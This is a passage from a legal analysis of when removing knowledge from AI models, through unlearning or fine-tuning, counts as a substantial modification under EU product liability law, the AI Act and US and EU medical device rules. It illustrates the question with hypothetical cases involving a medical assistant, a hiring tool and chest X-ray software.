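Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, counts as a manufacturer. Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification in two ways. If product safety law already sets a threshold for the product, that threshold applies. If it does not, a change is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

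- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the level of risk.

The fallback closely follows the Blue Guide, so added risk is already part of EU liability law.

It is less clear which of the two definitions applies to a general-purpose model. Hacker and Holweg would use the AI Act's definition in Article 3(23), so that both laws treat the same changes as substantial. They argue for a one-to-one match, in which each new provider under the AI Act is also a new manufacturer under the Directive. But Article 3(23) covers high-risk systems, and the product in case A is a model, so a court might turn to the Directive's fallback or to the General Product Safety Regulation. Hacker and Holweg also accept that a firm outside the AI Act's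 provider duties could still be liable as a manufacturer, which does not fit well with a one-to-one match.

Suppose the texts the firm in case A used to remove knowledge also covered toxins, and the edited model no longer recognises botulism. Botulism is a rare poisoning, often from badly preserved food, that causes drooping eyelids, blurred vision and spreading weakness. Another company builds a medical assistant on the edited model in 2027. A patient describes these symptoms, the assistant recommends rest, and the patient reaches hospital too late to avoid lasting injury.

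The firm is almost certainly not a provider under the one-third test. Under the Directive's fallback, however, the edit is probably substantial, because it changed the model's performance in a way the original developer did not foresee and created a new hazard. The firm would then count as the manufacturer of the edited model. The patient could claim against the company that sells the assistant and, if the model was defective, against the firm that supplied it as a component. The patient would still have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which would be easier against the maker of a medical assistant than against a firm that had clearly warned its customers about the missing knowledge.

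The firm could argue that its changes were within the original developer's control, because the Directive treats changes that a manufacturer authorises or consents to as within the manufacturer's control, and an open licence permits changes. But it would be surprising if a general permission to edit made the developer responsible for every edit anyone makes, especially edits it has never heard of.

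Under Article 11(1)(g), a firm that modifies a product is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor and old brakes. But fine-tuning can slightly alter almost every weight in a model, so it may leave no part of the file unchanged. A court would probably have to look at the model's behaviour instead. If the edited model gave dangerous advice about electrical wiring, the firm could put the same question to both the edited and original models many times. If the original gave the same advice about as often, the fault probably came from the original developer.

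Hacker and Holweg propose using the same comparison to divide responsibility. If only the edited model produces the harmful answer, the modifier is liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original provider is liable. If both contributed, the injured person may be able to claim full compensation from either. Both firms should therefore keep a copy of the original weights and their test results, particularly because under the Directive courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some situations, can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

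If the removal has no side effects, it creates no new hazard, and the firm would not be a manufacturer under Article 8(2). But the Directive also treats a company as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name on a product. The firm in case A offers the model under its own name, so it might be liable even for faults that were already in the original. It might also be unable to use the defence for unaffected parts, which only modifiers can use. Naming the original developer prominently would reduce this risk, though perhaps not remove it.

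### When a removal creates its own risk

The botulism example is also the main objection to counting only added risk. A firm that removes knowledge wants to make the model safer, but some users may need that knowledge, and nobody can tell how much harm the loss will do unless someone checks. Researchers have measured such side effects, and medical device regulators may review even a change intended to improve safety. If a regulator exempted every safety edit because of its purpose, firms would have much less reason to check.

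Supporters of the test can reply that it looks at the effect of an edit, not just its purpose. The Commission likewise treats the encryption program's update as substantial even though its purpose was security. A removal that makes a model miss poisonings adds a risk, and the firm should take on duties if that risk is serious enough.

This reply creates a practical problem, because every firm must do some testing to learn whether it has added risk and so has any duties. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that case-by-case testing can be onerous for firms that did not train the original model. They consider their scan only moderately burdensome, because a firm only has to examine the failures its edit might plausibly cause. In case A, the firm could give both models a few hundred questions on food poisoning, infections, vaccines and laboratory safety, and check whether the edited model still refuses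 dangerous requests on other subjects. That is far less work than the full evaluations in Article 55. The firm in case B would save less work, because it would also have to check for side effects on systemic risks such as cyberattacks.

The Cyber Resilience Act shows how a law can require checks without treating every change as creating a new product. Manufacturers must keep their risk assessment and technical documentation up to date whether or not an update is substantial. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers of products from before December 2027 must also be able to show, if an authority asks, that later updates were not substantial. A similar rule for models could require each modifier to keep a short record of its scan. The modifier would still judge its own work, but it would have to do so in writing, and an authority could look at the record after an accident.

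The duties that follow a substantial change can also be limited. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product the change does not affect. If an outsider's modification does not affect the cybersecurity of the product as a whole, the outsider is responsible only for the modified part. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. The AI Act similarly limits modifiers' duties, except those in Article 55.

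A regulator would still have to decide how to treat an edit that lowers one risk and raises another. Hacker and Holweg generally consider a modification substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk. But they make an exception if it improves the model in several respects and worsens it in only one, provided that the improvements matter most for the intended purpose. Case A's edit could be substantial for a medical assistant, where recognising poisonings matters a great deal, but this ability hardly matters for a programming assistant. The firm in case A sells a general-purpose model and does not know which of these its customers will build.

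It seems better to make different companies responsible for the two risks. The firm that edits the model would check for dangers that do not depend on a particular use, such as weaker refusals. The company that builds the medical assistant knows what the product is for, so it would check that the assistant recognises poisonings. Hacker and Holweg divide responsibility in much the same way when they discuss a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated manuals. They leave the risk of worker injuries to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems, because the fault lies in the system, not the model.

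This division works only if the medical company knows about the removal. A page listing the subjects the firm tried to remove would be enough to prompt a test on botulism. But if the firm is not a provider, Article 53 does not require it to supply even that page.

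## The case for exempting foreseen changes

Under the foreseen-change test, the amount of computing used for an edit does not matter if the original provider's assessment covered that edit, because somebody has already checked its effects. If an edit goes beyond that assessment, nobody has checked its effects, and whoever made the edit should check them.

The AI Act applies a test of this kind to high-risk AI systems but not to general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that help make sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire, and some that keep regulated products safe. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider assesses the system for an intended purpose, which provides a baseline for judging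 later changes.

### What makes a modification substantial

Article 3(23) defines a change to an AI system already on the market or in use as a substantial modification if the change was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose. A foreseen change is therefore not substantial, even if it alters the system's accuracy.

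A company that downloads a model and removes knowledge from it before building and assessing a hiring tool has not modified a system, because the removal is part of the product it assesses. The exemption covers only changes that the provider foresaw, so a customer cannot avoid the rule by writing its own plan for an edit.

Because the definition covers systems, it applies to filters and system prompts as well as weights. A firm would therefore still be subject to the test if it blocked unwanted answers with a filter instead of editing the weights. In his June 2026 paper for CERRE on this definition, Daniel Schnurr, a professor at the University of Regensburg, lists changes that may affect compliance, including unlearning, fine-tuning, distillation, new tools and prompts, reconfigured filters, and changes to human oversight.

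The paper's corporate supporters, including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, are not responsible for its contents. But companies like these would benefit from Schnurr's advice that routine updates should normally not count as substantial.

It is unclear what it means to "affect" compliance. Pacchiardi and colleagues take it to mean, roughly, that the system no longer complies. Schnurr also includes changes that alter how well a system meets the requirements, such as retraining that shifts accuracy between groups of people. A removal that only makes a hiring tool fairer could therefore be substantial on Schnurr's reading, while under Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition it never would be.

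Recital 128 supports Schnurr because it calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance. Its example is a new operating system, and nobody can tell in advance whether that will make a product better or worse. Schnurr's remark that the definition is "direction-neutral" is weaker support because it comes in a footnote about systems that stop being high-risk.

### Planning a removal in advance

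Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current user continues to use it. Under the same paragraph, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation and adds that the provider must have assessed the changes.

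A hiring tool that updates itself from recruiters' decisions could qualify for the exemption for systems that adapt automatically. An automatic routine that makes the tool unlearn an applicant's data after each valid deletion request might also qualify. When an engineer runs unlearning once to fix a particular problem, the system is not adapting automatically, so the provider would have to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23).

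The Act does not specify how detailed a plan must be. If a provider only had to write that "data may be removed from time to time", it could exempt almost any removal. Recital 128 suggests that the provider must have tested the change. For example, a provider could remove the records of 500 randomly chosen people, measure the effects on accuracy and fairness, and repeat the trial 20 times. Its plan could then cover the removal of up to 500 people's records by the same method, provided the results stay within stated limits.

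Schnurr also expects changes to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. He points out that providers decide how broad that assessment is, and so influence who has to do the work later. A vendor that plans for no removals has less testing to do, but any customer that edits the tool may then have to assess it again.

A plan covers only the system it was written for, which is a weakness when systems depend on each other. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's AI system scores patients' risks before surgery. The provider releases a planned update that improves the scores for elderly patients. A separate system on the ward uses the scores to decide when to raise an alarm, and it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

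### Who becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, lists who becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The list includes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk (Article 25(1)(b)) and anyone who changes the intended purpose of another AI system in a way that makes it high-risk (Article 25(1)(c)).

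Article 25(1)(c) has no exception for foreseen changes, and it can apply without a technical change. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company sends CVs to a general-purpose chatbot with a carefully written prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruiting tool without changing the model. Schnurr finds it less clear what happens if HR staff only use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates.

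The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must still help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, specifies what this can include:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

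The original provider does not have to do any of this if it clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could make that statement, but it would make little sense for the vendor of a hiring tool, which is high-risk from the start.

Under the amended Article 25(4), a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the system's provider on what information and help the company will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. If somebody built a hiring tool on case A's edited model, the firm in case A might therefore have to disclose what it had removed, even if it had no duties under Article 53. It is hard to see how this would work when customers can download the model anonymously. The amendment still makes breaches of Article 25(2)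 and (4) punishable by fines.

### Removing data and bias from a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor fine-tunes case A's original model on old applications to build a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The vendor carries out a conformity assessment for that purpose. A retailer buys the tool and runs it on its own servers, with access to the weights. The example and its figures are invented, though Schnurr discusses a similar tool.

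The retailer finds that the tool reveals health details of former applicants with some prompting, and that it gives lower scores to people whose names suggest a particular ethnic background. The retailer uses unlearning to remove the health details and the biased association.

The vendor expected deletion requests, and its plan covers removing the details of up to 500 people by a method it tested. The retailer uses that method to remove the details of 40 people, so this edit is not a substantial modification. The plan does not mention biased associations, so the retailer has to ask what the edit to those associations did.

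The retailer might prefer to have the vendor fix the bias, because the vendor would remain the provider if it made the change. But the retailer may have found the bias by using data on its applicants' ethnic origin. The new Article 4a allows users of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party receives or accesses the data. The retailer can therefore describe the bias to the vendor but apparently cannot send the data the vendor would need to reproduce it.

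In its assessment, the vendor found that the tool agreed with experienced recruiters on 88% of applications, and it set 85% as the minimum appropriate level. The retailer's edit reduces the gap between the two groups' shortlisting rates from 8 percentage points to 2, but it also lowers agreement with recruiters to 83%, which is below that minimum. The edit therefore affects compliance with Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If agreement had stayed at 88%, the result would depend on whether an improvement in fairness alone can "affect" compliance.

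The recruiters may share the tool's bias, in which case some of the lost agreement is not a loss of accuracy. The retailer would need a better measure, such as its hires' later job performance, and it may not have one.

Removing the association does not change the tool's intended purpose, because the tool still ranks applicants for the same jobs. Using the edited tool to choose employees for promotion would change that purpose. Schnurr considers it less clear whether extending such a tool from entry-level jobs to every job a company advertises is a large enough change.

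| What the retailer does | Does it become the provider of the hiring tool? |
| --- | --- |
| Removes 40 people's data as the vendor planned | No |
| Removes the bias, and accuracy falls below the minimum | Yes |
| Removes the bias, with no other effect | Unclear |
| Uses the tool for promotions, which the vendor did not assess | Yes |

Because accuracy has fallen, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess it again. Under the Blue Guide's approach, the retailer would not have to repeat tests on aspects the edit did not affect.

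The retailer does not become the provider of the general-purpose model inside the tool. If it used 1 million tokens, its edit took about 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP, and the one-third threshold for this model is 5 million times higher. An edit to a model's weights can therefore create a new system under the Act without creating a new model. The retailer has to document and test its hiring tool, but it does not have to provide a summary of the model's training data.

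### Unlearning as a way to comply

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, argue that unlearning could help companies meet the AI Act's requirements. They identify six uses:

- improving accuracy, for example by removing the influence of mislabelled data
- reducing bias
- protecting confidential training data from attackers
- undoing data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data
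- preventing other dangerous outputs, such as bad medical advice or help with biological weapons
- avoiding outputs that infringe copyright.

If one of these removals succeeds after a system is on sale, it changes how well the system meets the Act's requirements. On Schnurr's reading, that change may be enough to make the removal a substantial modification, so a provider could have to repeat its conformity assessment because it fixed a fault. The foreseen-change test reduces this problem for removals that a provider can anticipate, such as deleting personal data, but it does little when the fault is a bias that nobody suspected.

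Even well-meant removals are worth testing. Marino and colleagues report that unlearning can reduce accuracy, especially as the amount of forgotten data grows, and that it can introduce bias. Removing some people's data can make other people's data easier to extract. If a model forgets a record too thoroughly, its unusual behaviour can reveal that the record was in the training data. When the retailer removes the 40 people's health details, it should therefore try to extract information from the model about them and about the applicants whose data remains.

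Unlearning also cannot fill gaps in the training data. If the hiring tool performs badly for an ethnic group because the old applications included few of its members, there is nothing to remove, and the vendor needs more data. The retailer could easily mistake this problem for a biased association.

Unlearning also does not fix every legal problem. Article 10 sets quality requirements for the data behind a high-risk system, and Marino and colleagues think companies must meet them in the dataset itself. They say lawmakers or courts should clarify the point. If they are right, the retailer could remove the bias and still inherit a legal problem with data it has never seen. It would need the vendor's documentation to check whether the data met the requirements.

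### Dates and missing guidelines

The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. In the amendment, the European Union attributes the delay to a lack of standards, guidance and national authorities.

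Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a vendor removes a bias from its hiring tool in November 2027, the tool can stay exempt, but if it waits until January 2028 and the removal counts as a significant design change, the whole tool must comply. Vendors therefore have a reason to make such changes before the relevant date, and one that finds a bias in 2028 may be tempted to leave it alone. That vendor may also be unable to show that it planned the change in an initial conformity assessment, because a tool already on the market by the relevant date may never have had one.

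The European Commission has to write guidelines on substantial modification, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96*. The Commission promises them in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, along with separate guidelines on responsibilities in the AI value chain. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported in January that the AI Office was drafting guidance for publication during the year.

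The Commission does not appear to have published its guidelines on substantial modification by early December 2026. On 19 May, after missing a February deadline, it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The draft helps the retailer establish that a hiring tool is high-risk, but not whether unlearning substantially modifies it. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines on substantial modification list changes that qualify and changes that do not. An entry on removing personal data would settle a common case.

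### Why the test suits general-purpose models badly

A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in the sense of Article 3(23), and its provider does not carry out a conformity assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore conclude that the article's definition does not carry over directly to such models. They do consider borrowing its idea of foresight, so that a provider could anticipate certain kinds and amounts of change and make sure in advance that the model would still comply after them.

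To do this rigorously, the provider would need to know how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. The effect of further training depends on the new data, which the provider has not seen. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put a limit on the change, and doubt that one will appear soon. They have the same doubt about most unlearning methods.

The same difficulty affects a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model, but its vendor can run trial removals and check how they affect one task. The developer of case A's model would have to consider every task customers might give it and every text a modifier might use.

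A formal definition of unlearning that Marino and colleagues adopt comes close to the kind of limit a regulator would want. It compares unlearning with retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data. Both processes involve chance, so each could produce many different models. For any group B of possible models, the definition requires that:

P(unlearned model is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in B) + δ

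The same must hold with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set how much the probabilities may differ, and if both are zero, unlearning is exactly as good as retraining. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and B contains all models that miss a required level of accuracy. If a retrained model had a 2% chance of missing that level, an unlearned one would have at most about a 2.2% chance.

With such a guarantee, a provider could assess retraining in advance and apply the result to unlearning. But the guarantee only limits how much the unlearned model differs from a retrained one, so the provider would still need to find out how retraining changes the original model. Marino and colleagues also note that checking the condition directly is computationally infeasible for large models. And the definition assumes a known set of examples to forget, whereas knowledge of virology may come from many texts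 that each contain only a small part of it.

A more practical plan would set conditions for the edited model instead of predicting its behaviour. Case B's developer could state in its Model Report that outsiders may remove biology knowledge by a specified method if the edited model passes set tests for refusals, cyberattack skills and general ability. A firm that followed the plan and published its results would not become a provider. The exemption would still depend partly on measured behaviour, because the firm would have to run the tests, but the developer would have chosen the measurements and limits beforehand. Medical device regulators already approve similar plans, called predetermined change control plans.

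Someone would also have to approve such a plan, and the AI Office receives Model Reports but does not certify models before release. In case A, there is no Model Report to put the plan in, and the original developer has little reason to test edits for firms that download its weights.

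## How medical device law treats changed devices

Medical device regulators have spent decades deciding when a changed product needs a new review. In the United States, most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k), an application in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class. Both systems have separate rules for changes by the maker and changes by anyone else, and neither bases those rules on how much work a change took.

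In a hypothetical example, a company sells software that looks for five conditions on chest X-rays, including tuberculosis. Scars from old infections often trigger false alarms. Among 10,000 scans, 20 show active tuberculosis. The software flags 18 of these but also 400 others, so only about one tuberculosis alarm in 23 is correct. The company decides to drop tuberculosis from the product. It could hide the tuberculosis result and leave the neural network unchanged, much as a filter blocks a chatbot's answers. Or it could retrain the network to recognise only the other four conditions, which changes the weights, as unlearning does.

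### The maker's own changes in the United States

FDA regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires the maker of a 510(k) device to submit a new application before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change to its intended use. The maker cannot legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. The FDA values the regulation's open wording because it is more flexible than a rigid list of changes.

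A change that improves safety can need a new application. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) states that the significant effect can be positive or negative. If a maker changes its software to reduce a known risk or in response to reports of harm, and intends the effect to be significant, it will likely need a new 510(k). For example, the maker of an infusion pump might split its single alarm for a blocked line into two so that nurses can tell where the blockage is. The new alarms should make the pump safer, but the maker has to apply because a blockage that nobody resolves correctly could seriously harm a patient.

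The FDA doesn't explain this policy at length, but the reason is fairly clear. It cleared the pump on evidence about the old alarm, and the maker's belief that the new alarms are better is not evidence that they are. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker must apply for a new clearance even when its own routine tests find nothing unexpected.

The FDA's flowchart for software takes the maker through five questions:

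1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or the device? If so, the maker probably needs no new 510(k).
2. Does it only return the software to the specification the FDA last cleared? If so, the maker probably needs no new 510(k).
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control effectively? If so, the maker probably needs one.
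4. Does it involve a new or altered safeguard that is necessary to prevent serious harm? If so, the maker probably needs one.
5. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance that relate directly to the intended use? If so, the maker probably needs one.

Serious harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that requires professional treatment. Makers usually judge risk by combining the severity of a harm with its probability, but traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure. If a maker can't estimate the overall probability of harm in some other way, the FDA tells it to judge the risk by severity alone.

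The cybersecurity exemption is narrow. It covers a maker that adds encryption and passcodes for remote users, if the maker has checked that nothing else changes. If the maker finds any other effect, even an unintended one, it has to go through the remaining questions. EU cybersecurity law is more permissive, because a security update can change a product's functions without being a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act.

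### Removing tuberculosis from the software

If the false alarms have led doctors to isolate healthy people or give them months of antibiotics, the company is responding to harm and will likely need a new 510(k), regardless of the flowchart's result. If they have only annoyed radiologists, the company starts with the flowchart's first question. The change is unrelated to cybersecurity, and it doesn't restore the cleared specification, because that specification included tuberculosis.

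On the third question, the nearest example in the FDA guidance is a brain activity monitor that displays two calculated measurements. The maker removes one, and the FDA finds no new risk. But the maker had surveyed its customers and learned that they did not use that measurement in clinical decisions. A clinic that relied on the tuberculosis flag may assume that a patient without a flag does not have tuberculosis. Untreated tuberculosis can kill the patient and spread to others, so for such customers the removal creates a risk of serious harm.

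The company could sensibly add an on-screen warning that the software no longer looks for tuberculosis. But if the warning is necessary to prevent serious harm, it is a new safeguard, and the answer to the fourth question is yes. The answer to the fifth question also suggests that the company needs a new application, because finding tuberculosis was one of the clinical functions for which the FDA cleared the product. The company could avoid a new application only with good evidence that doctors had been ignoring the software's tuberculosis flags.

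Retraining makes an application even more likely. Suppose the retrained network finds 87% of pneumonia cases, down from 91%, so the company has changed two categories when it meant to change one. In an FDA example, a manufacturer enhances the software that an intensive care monitor uses to detect dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA requires a new 510(k) because the enhancement changes how many real events the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises.

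It is less clear whether dropping one condition out of five is a major change in intended use, because the product still reads chest X-rays for the same doctors and patients. The company doesn't have to answer that question, since an effect on safety or effectiveness is enough. It must also correct the label, which means consulting the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). If either guidance leads to a new 510(k), the company probably has to submit one.

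Makers cannot avoid review by dividing a large change into small ones. At each change, the FDA expects the maker to compare the device with the version the agency last cleared, not the previous one. If the company retrained its network every month and its pneumonia detection rate fell by half a percentage point each time, the losses would add up until the company had to apply for a new clearance. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models contain no such rule for successive edits.

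Even when a design change needs no application, the FDA's quality rules require the maker to review, approve and document it, and an inspector can ask to see the file. The FDA considers these steps sufficient for many software changes.

### Approving changes before they happen

Since December 2022, US makers have had another option. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. If the maker later carries out a change as the plan describes, it needs no new application, even for a change that would otherwise have required one. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI software dates from December 2024, and the agency updated it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

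- a description of the planned modifications, including whether the software makes them automatically and whether they will be the same for all users
- a protocol for carrying them out, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way users receive the update
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together.

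Section 515C also requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker cannot rely on a plan to fix an inadequate product later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device the FDA compared it with. Makers cannot use a version changed under a plan as the comparison for a new 510(k), which stops products from drifting step by step away from anything the FDA has examined. The FDA can require makers to update the labelling as the device changes and to notify users if it stops working as intended.

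The X-ray company could have reduced its false alarms without a new application if it had planned for them. Its plan might have allowed it to retrain the tuberculosis category on new scans if the software still found at least 85% of real cases and no other category lost more than one percentage point. Removing the category fits such a plan less well. Tuberculosis is one of the device's approved indications, the conditions for which doctors may use it, and the FDA expects planned modifications to keep a device within its intended use and generally within its approved indications.

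These plans are the closest existing precedent for the plan sketched earlier for case B, in which the original developer would approve removals of biology knowledge in advance. But a device maker carries out the planned changes itself, with its own data and under its own quality system, whereas in case B strangers would edit the model. The FDA also reviews a device plan before the maker can use it, while the AI Office approves neither models nor plans.

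### Significant changes in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, makers of the highest-risk devices need approval from their notified body for any change that could affect a device's safety and performance or the conditions for its use. As in the United States, the wording does not distinguish changes that improve a device from changes that make it worse.

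The most detailed EU document on changed devices is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), written by representatives of the member states. It concerns older devices with certificates or declarations under the directives that the current regulation replaced. Makers may keep selling these devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, as long as they do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. The guidance sets out which changes count as significant under this transitional rule. It is not binding and does not cover the ordinary approval of changes. A maker that makes a significant change must have the changed device assessed under the new regulation before selling it.

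The group's flowchart has five charts, covering intended purpose (A), design (B), software (C), materials (D) and sterilisation (E). Each change goes through every chart that applies, and it counts as significant if any chart gives that result. A maker who finds that a change is not significant has to justify and document that finding, and show the documentation to the authorities on request.

Under chart A, extending a device's purpose to a new disease, group of patients or kind of user is a significant change, but limiting it by deleting a disease or restricting the patients is not. The group doesn't give a reason, but the original assessment covered the wider use and so, in most cases, also the narrower one. Removing tuberculosis is therefore not a significant change under chart A.

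The company then moves to chart C, where the way it removes the category matters. Disabling a feature that doesn't interact with other features is normally not a significant change, as long as the balance of benefit and risk does not get worse. Hiding the tuberculosis result disables such a feature. For every 10,000 scans, it would spare 400 people a false alarm, but 18 people with the disease would lose a warning. That trade may well be good where tuberculosis is rare and radiologists look for it anyway, but it probably isn't in a country with much tuberculosis and few radiologists.

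Retraining the network is a change of algorithm. Under chart C, every change of algorithm is significant, but in the accompanying text the Medical Device Coordination Group limits this to changes that affect the device's operating principles or control and may alter a diagnosis or treatment. The retrained network misses some cases of pneumonia that the old one found, so the change is probably significant under both the chart and the text. A retraining that left the other four categories unchanged would be harder to classify.

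As an exception to the charts, a change is normally not significant if it is part of a corrective action that a national authority has assessed and accepted. If the false alarms were harming patients and an authority accepted the retrained network as the remedy, the company could keep its old certificate. In the United States, the same harm would make a new application more likely. Under both rules, though, a regulator examines the fix before the maker can rely on it. The EU exception depends on the authority's acceptance, not the maker's good intentions, and the maker must still submit the change to its notified body if their agreed procedure requires it.

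Like the FDA, the group also normally treats security updates and repairs that restore software to its original specification as not significant. It considers removing or silencing an alarm system significant. If the X-ray software moved suspected tuberculosis cases to the top of the radiologist's list, an authority might regard the flag as an alarm and its removal as significant, even if the company only hid the result.

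### Changes by somebody else in the United States

The firms in cases A and B are outsiders, so the rules on outsiders fit them more closely. US law treats an outsider as a remanufacturer if its work on a finished device significantly alters the device's intended use or its performance or safety specifications. The FDA moved this definition from section 820.3(w) to 820.3(a) when it reorganised its quality rules on 2 February 2026. The wording was the same in July 2026, according to the government's online edition of the rules (eCFR, *Quality Management System Regulation*, 2024).

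The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) distinguishes remanufacturing from servicing, which returns a device to the original maker's specifications. A change is generally significant if it takes the device outside those specifications, introduces new risks or significantly modifies existing ones. This guidance was still the final version when the FDA updated its web page *Remanufacturing and Servicing Medical Devices* in February 2026.

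Improving a device can also count as remanufacturing it. The FDA gives the example of a repairer who replaces the cracked lens of an endoscope, a camera for looking inside the body. If the new lens has the same optical properties as the old one, the repairer has serviced the endoscope. If the lens comes from a better model by the same maker, the repairer has remanufactured it. The FDA has cleared both models, but nobody has reviewed an endoscope that combines their parts.

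The agency is stricter about software. It lists activities that are probably not remanufacturing, such as installing the maker's own updates, reinstalling the original software, and going back to an earlier configuration. Most other software changes probably are remanufacturing, because they affect the software's structure, requirements and known faults. The agency advises an outsider that disagrees to write down its reasons in detail. The only cybersecurity updates on the list are those the original maker has authorised. An outsider that writes its own security patch may therefore be a remanufacturer, even though the maker usually needs no new 510(k) for the same patch.

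A remanufacturer has broadly the same duties as the original maker. It must register with the FDA, list the device, report injuries and malfunctions, and run a quality system. If the type of device needs clearance or approval, the remanufacturer must obtain its own before it starts. The FDA generally does not enforce its device requirements against independent companies that only service devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024), a law firm's note.

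The agency has some evidence for distinguishing remanufacturing from servicing. In 2018 it reviewed complaints and reports that blamed injuries and deaths on poor servicing, and it concluded that most of them concerned remanufacturing. This suggests that changes beyond the original specification cause more trouble than repairs, though the review doesn't show how often remanufacturing goes wrong, because it started from complaints.

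Suppose an independent company buys the X-ray software, removes tuberculosis from the findings it reports, and sells the edited version to clinics. If the company does this with a setting the original maker provides, it has probably only used the product as designed. If it retrains the network, it is almost certainly a remanufacturer, because the product no longer meets its specification for tuberculosis and may no longer meet the one for pneumonia. If it writes its own code to hide the tuberculosis result, it is probably a remanufacturer too.

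### Changes by somebody else in the European Union

Article 16(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, lists three ways in which a distributor, importer or any other person takes on a manufacturer's obligations:

- selling a device under its own name or trademark, unless it is a distributor or importer with an agreement under which the label names the original manufacturer, who stays responsible
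- changing the intended purpose of a device already on the market
- modifying such a device in a way that may affect its compliance with the regulation.

The main amendments since 2017 dealt with transition periods, interruptions of supply and the EU's device database, and did not change this wording. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group (2018), anyone who falls under Article 16(1) must register as a manufacturer, put the device through the appropriate conformity assessment and take over the identification codes on its label.

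The second ground covers any change of purpose, including one that narrows it. If the original maker deletes a disease from its X-ray software, the transitional guidance treats the change as a limitation, which is not significant. An outsider who deletes the same disease has changed the intended purpose, and Article 16(1) contains no exception for insignificant changes. A court might read one into it, but the company selling the edited software could not count on that. Retraining the software would also bring the company under the third ground, which requires only that compliance *may* be affected.

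Article 25 of the AI Act has the same three grounds for high-risk systems: name, modification and purpose. It is more lenient on modifications because, unlike Article 16(1), it exempts those that the original provider foresaw in its assessment.

In the EU, a company that puts its own name on another company's device becomes the manufacturer unless it has the kind of agreement described above. But in the United States, the FDA does not require a company that sells a device under its own label to submit a 510(k) if it meets certain conditions. Hacker and Holweg propose that a company should become a model's provider by putting its name on the model, which follows the European approach.

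The table gives the likely result for each way of removing tuberculosis.

| Rule | Hiding the result | Retraining the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New 510(k) for the maker (US) | Likely, unless doctors did not rely on the result | Very likely |
| Significant change by the maker of an older device (EU) | No, if benefit and risk stay in balance | Probably, unless an authority accepted it as a corrective action |
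| Remanufacturing by an outsider (US) | Probably, unless the maker authorised it | Almost certainly |
| Manufacturer's obligations for an outsider (EU) | Probably, because the purpose changes | Yes |

### Devices under the AI Act

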